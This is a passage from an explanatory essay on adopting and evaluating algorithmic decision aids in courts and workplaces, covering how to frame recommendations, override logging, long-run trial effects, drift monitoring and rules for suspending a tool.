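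Suppose 100 defendants have the same record and an average 28% risk of missing court, and the county's threshold for detention is 25%. A tool that only predicts risk would recommend detention for all of them. But the judge will jail 20 of them regardless, because police reported that they tried to flee, and will follow the tool for the other 80. If 12 of the 20 would miss court, then so would 16 of the 80, or 20%. The recommendation affects only those 80, and their risk is below the threshold, so the tool should recommend release for all 100.

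To design recommendations this way, the county has to know how judges respond, which it can learn by varying the recommendations in an experiment. It also needs to be open about the design, because a new judge who took the recommendation literally might release all 100 defendants. Noti and Chen kept their risk estimates separate from the rule for showing them, partly so that nobody would distort the estimates to influence the reader. A court could likewise display the 28% estimate next to the recommendation and explain why the two seem to conflict.

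Designers also need to know what people misunderstand. In Gillis and colleagues' experiment on estimating math scores, the gap between estimates for men and women seemed to arise because participants misunderstood how age and education relate to math ability in each group. They did not rate women below men with similar profiles. A general warning about bias might therefore have helped less than the separate averages did.

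A machine can be slow to learn by trial and error which advice works best. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, analyze a machine that recommends an action to a human and learns from the results. They measure regret, the reward lost compared with always using the best available combination of rules. Suppose the human follows one fixed rule and the machine has N possible rules for giving advice. If the two share all their information and know each other's rules, the machine can keep regret from growing faster than the square root of ln N. If the human has private information or the two don't know each other's rules, worst-case regret grows with the square root of N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 multiplies regret by about 1.4 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

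Learning can be faster in easier settings, but a court with a few thousand hearings a year would do better to compare a handful of designs than to search through thousands.

### First impressions, reasons and feedback

The evidence best supports having people form a view before they see the score. In the experiment that Noti and Chen reanalyzed, this order produced the most accurate human predictions, and they cite other studies with similar findings. A written first view also shows how much the score changed the decision. However, the evidence comes mainly from experiments outside courts and workplaces. The imitation that Noti and Chen observed also suggests that people's first views gradually become less independent when they receive constant advice.

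The case for requiring reasons for overrides rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A reason gives the defendant or worker something to answer, and it lets the institution check which reasons lead to good decisions. Suppose judges release 200 people against the advice of a tool that gave each a 30% risk of missing court. Of the 100 released because a relative promised to drive them, 12 miss court, compared with 31 of the 100 released because they seemed sincere. These results suggest that judges should give weight to the promise of a ride and be more skeptical of apparent sincerity. The court can't evaluate decisions to detain people against the tool's advice in the same way, because it never observes whether those people would have missed court (the selective labels problem).

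Requiring reasons only for overrides might also discourage good overrides, since agreeing with the tool would take less work. A court could avoid this by asking for a short reason in every case, or in a random sample of cases that includes some where the official agreed with the tool.

People learn from feedback only if it includes the information they need. Noti and Chen's participants saw the algorithm's estimates but not what the defendants went on to do. Their first estimates improved relative to the algorithm's, but this led to only slightly better predictions of real outcomes. A court that wants judges to predict better should therefore report outcomes to them, though whether this improves their decisions remains to be tested.

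### Why short trials can mislead

People may use a tool differently after a year than in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which a made-up example can illustrate.

| A judge's experience with the tool | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | 30 |
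| Uses it for the first time | 25 |
| Has used it for a year | 32 |
| Has used it for a year, then loses it | 34 |

The immediate effect is the change in errors when a judge first uses the tool, here 5 fewer. The habituation effect is the change from first use to regular use, here 7 more. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between always and never having the tool, which is 2 more errors. The skilling effect is the difference between a judge who has lost the tool and one who never had it, here 4 more errors, perhaps because the judge has become less practiced at assessing cases alone.

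A one-week trial would show that the tool prevents errors, although in the long run it causes them. A longer trial could also mislead if the same judge had the tool in some cases and not in others. After a year, the judge might make 32 errors per 100 cases with the tool and 34 without it. The tool would seem to prevent 2 errors per 100 cases, even though the judge made only 30 before starting to use it.

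The Dane County trial also randomized individual cases. According to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues found no evidence of effects carrying over from one case to the next, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect them.

To separate the four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. It randomly assigns some decision makers to use the tool throughout and others never to use it. The rest either start or stop using it at different times. They support the design with mathematical analysis and simulations, and acknowledge that it can make estimates less precise. It also needs many decision makers, so a county with three judges would have to run the trial jointly with other counties, while an employer with 200 supervisors could run it alone.

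### A procedure for adopting and withdrawing a model

An institution that wants to use a model could follow seven steps, some of which have better support than others.

| Step | What the institution does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the objective | States the outcome, the cost of each error, the threshold and the constraints | Argument |
| Validate locally | Compares predictions with local outcomes, overall and by group | Evidence that tools can be miscalibrated |
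| Randomize the advice | Compares decisions made with and without it | Evidence from trials that this is practical and can reveal a lack of benefit |
| Log overrides | Records the advice, first view, final decision and reasons | Evidence that the quality of overrides varies; argument that giving reasons improves it |
| Give notice and appeal | Shows people their data and lets someone with authority correct the result | Law in some cases; otherwise argument and examples of past failures |
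| Monitor drift | Checks whether predictions stay accurate as conditions change | Statistical argument |
| Fix conditions for withdrawal | Decides in advance what will stop the tool | Argument |

An institution should first publish its objective, because otherwise it could choose its measure of success after seeing the results. If a county promised fewer missed court dates, for example, shorter hearings should not count as success.

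Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that randomizing the advice is possible even where the law requires a human decision, because a person still decides every case. A county could also use their method to evaluate a more lenient grid that no judge saw during the trial.

Some people may object to letting chance determine which defendants have a score in their file. The objection is weaker while nobody knows whether the score helps, provided both groups get the same hearing and right to appeal. If the trial shows a clear benefit or harm, the court should stop it and apply the result to everyone. The notice to defendants should cover the trial as well as the score.

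Predictions can become less accurate even if the model never changes. A court may start sending reminders, which lowers the risk of missed dates at every score. A warehouse may introduce heavier boxes, which lowers packing rates even though nobody is working less hard. The institution can detect such changes by regularly comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose a tool gives 400 released people a 20% risk each of missing court, for an expected total of 80 missed dates. Chance alone would usually keep the total between 64 and 96, so if 110 people miss court, the court should investigate.

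Before staff come to depend on a tool, the institution should decide what would make it stop using that tool. A county might suspend bail recommendations if predictions fall outside the expected range for two consecutive quarters, or if defendants cannot get their data before the hearing. An employer might stop using a productivity score if a random check finds that more than 2% of proposed dismissals rest on faulty records. If Michigan's unemployment agency had checked 50 of its automated fraud findings in the first month, it would probably have found about 46 errors.

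Someone other than the vendor or the manager who bought the tool should have the power to suspend it. The institution also needs a plan for working without it. A court that suspends an automatic release rule, for example, must have enough judges available, or people will wait longer in jail. The skilling effect is another reason to plan ahead, because judges who have relied on a score for years may decide worse without it than they did before they had it. A court could keep a random share of cases free of scores even after the trial of the tool ends, which would give judges regular practice and preserve a comparison group.
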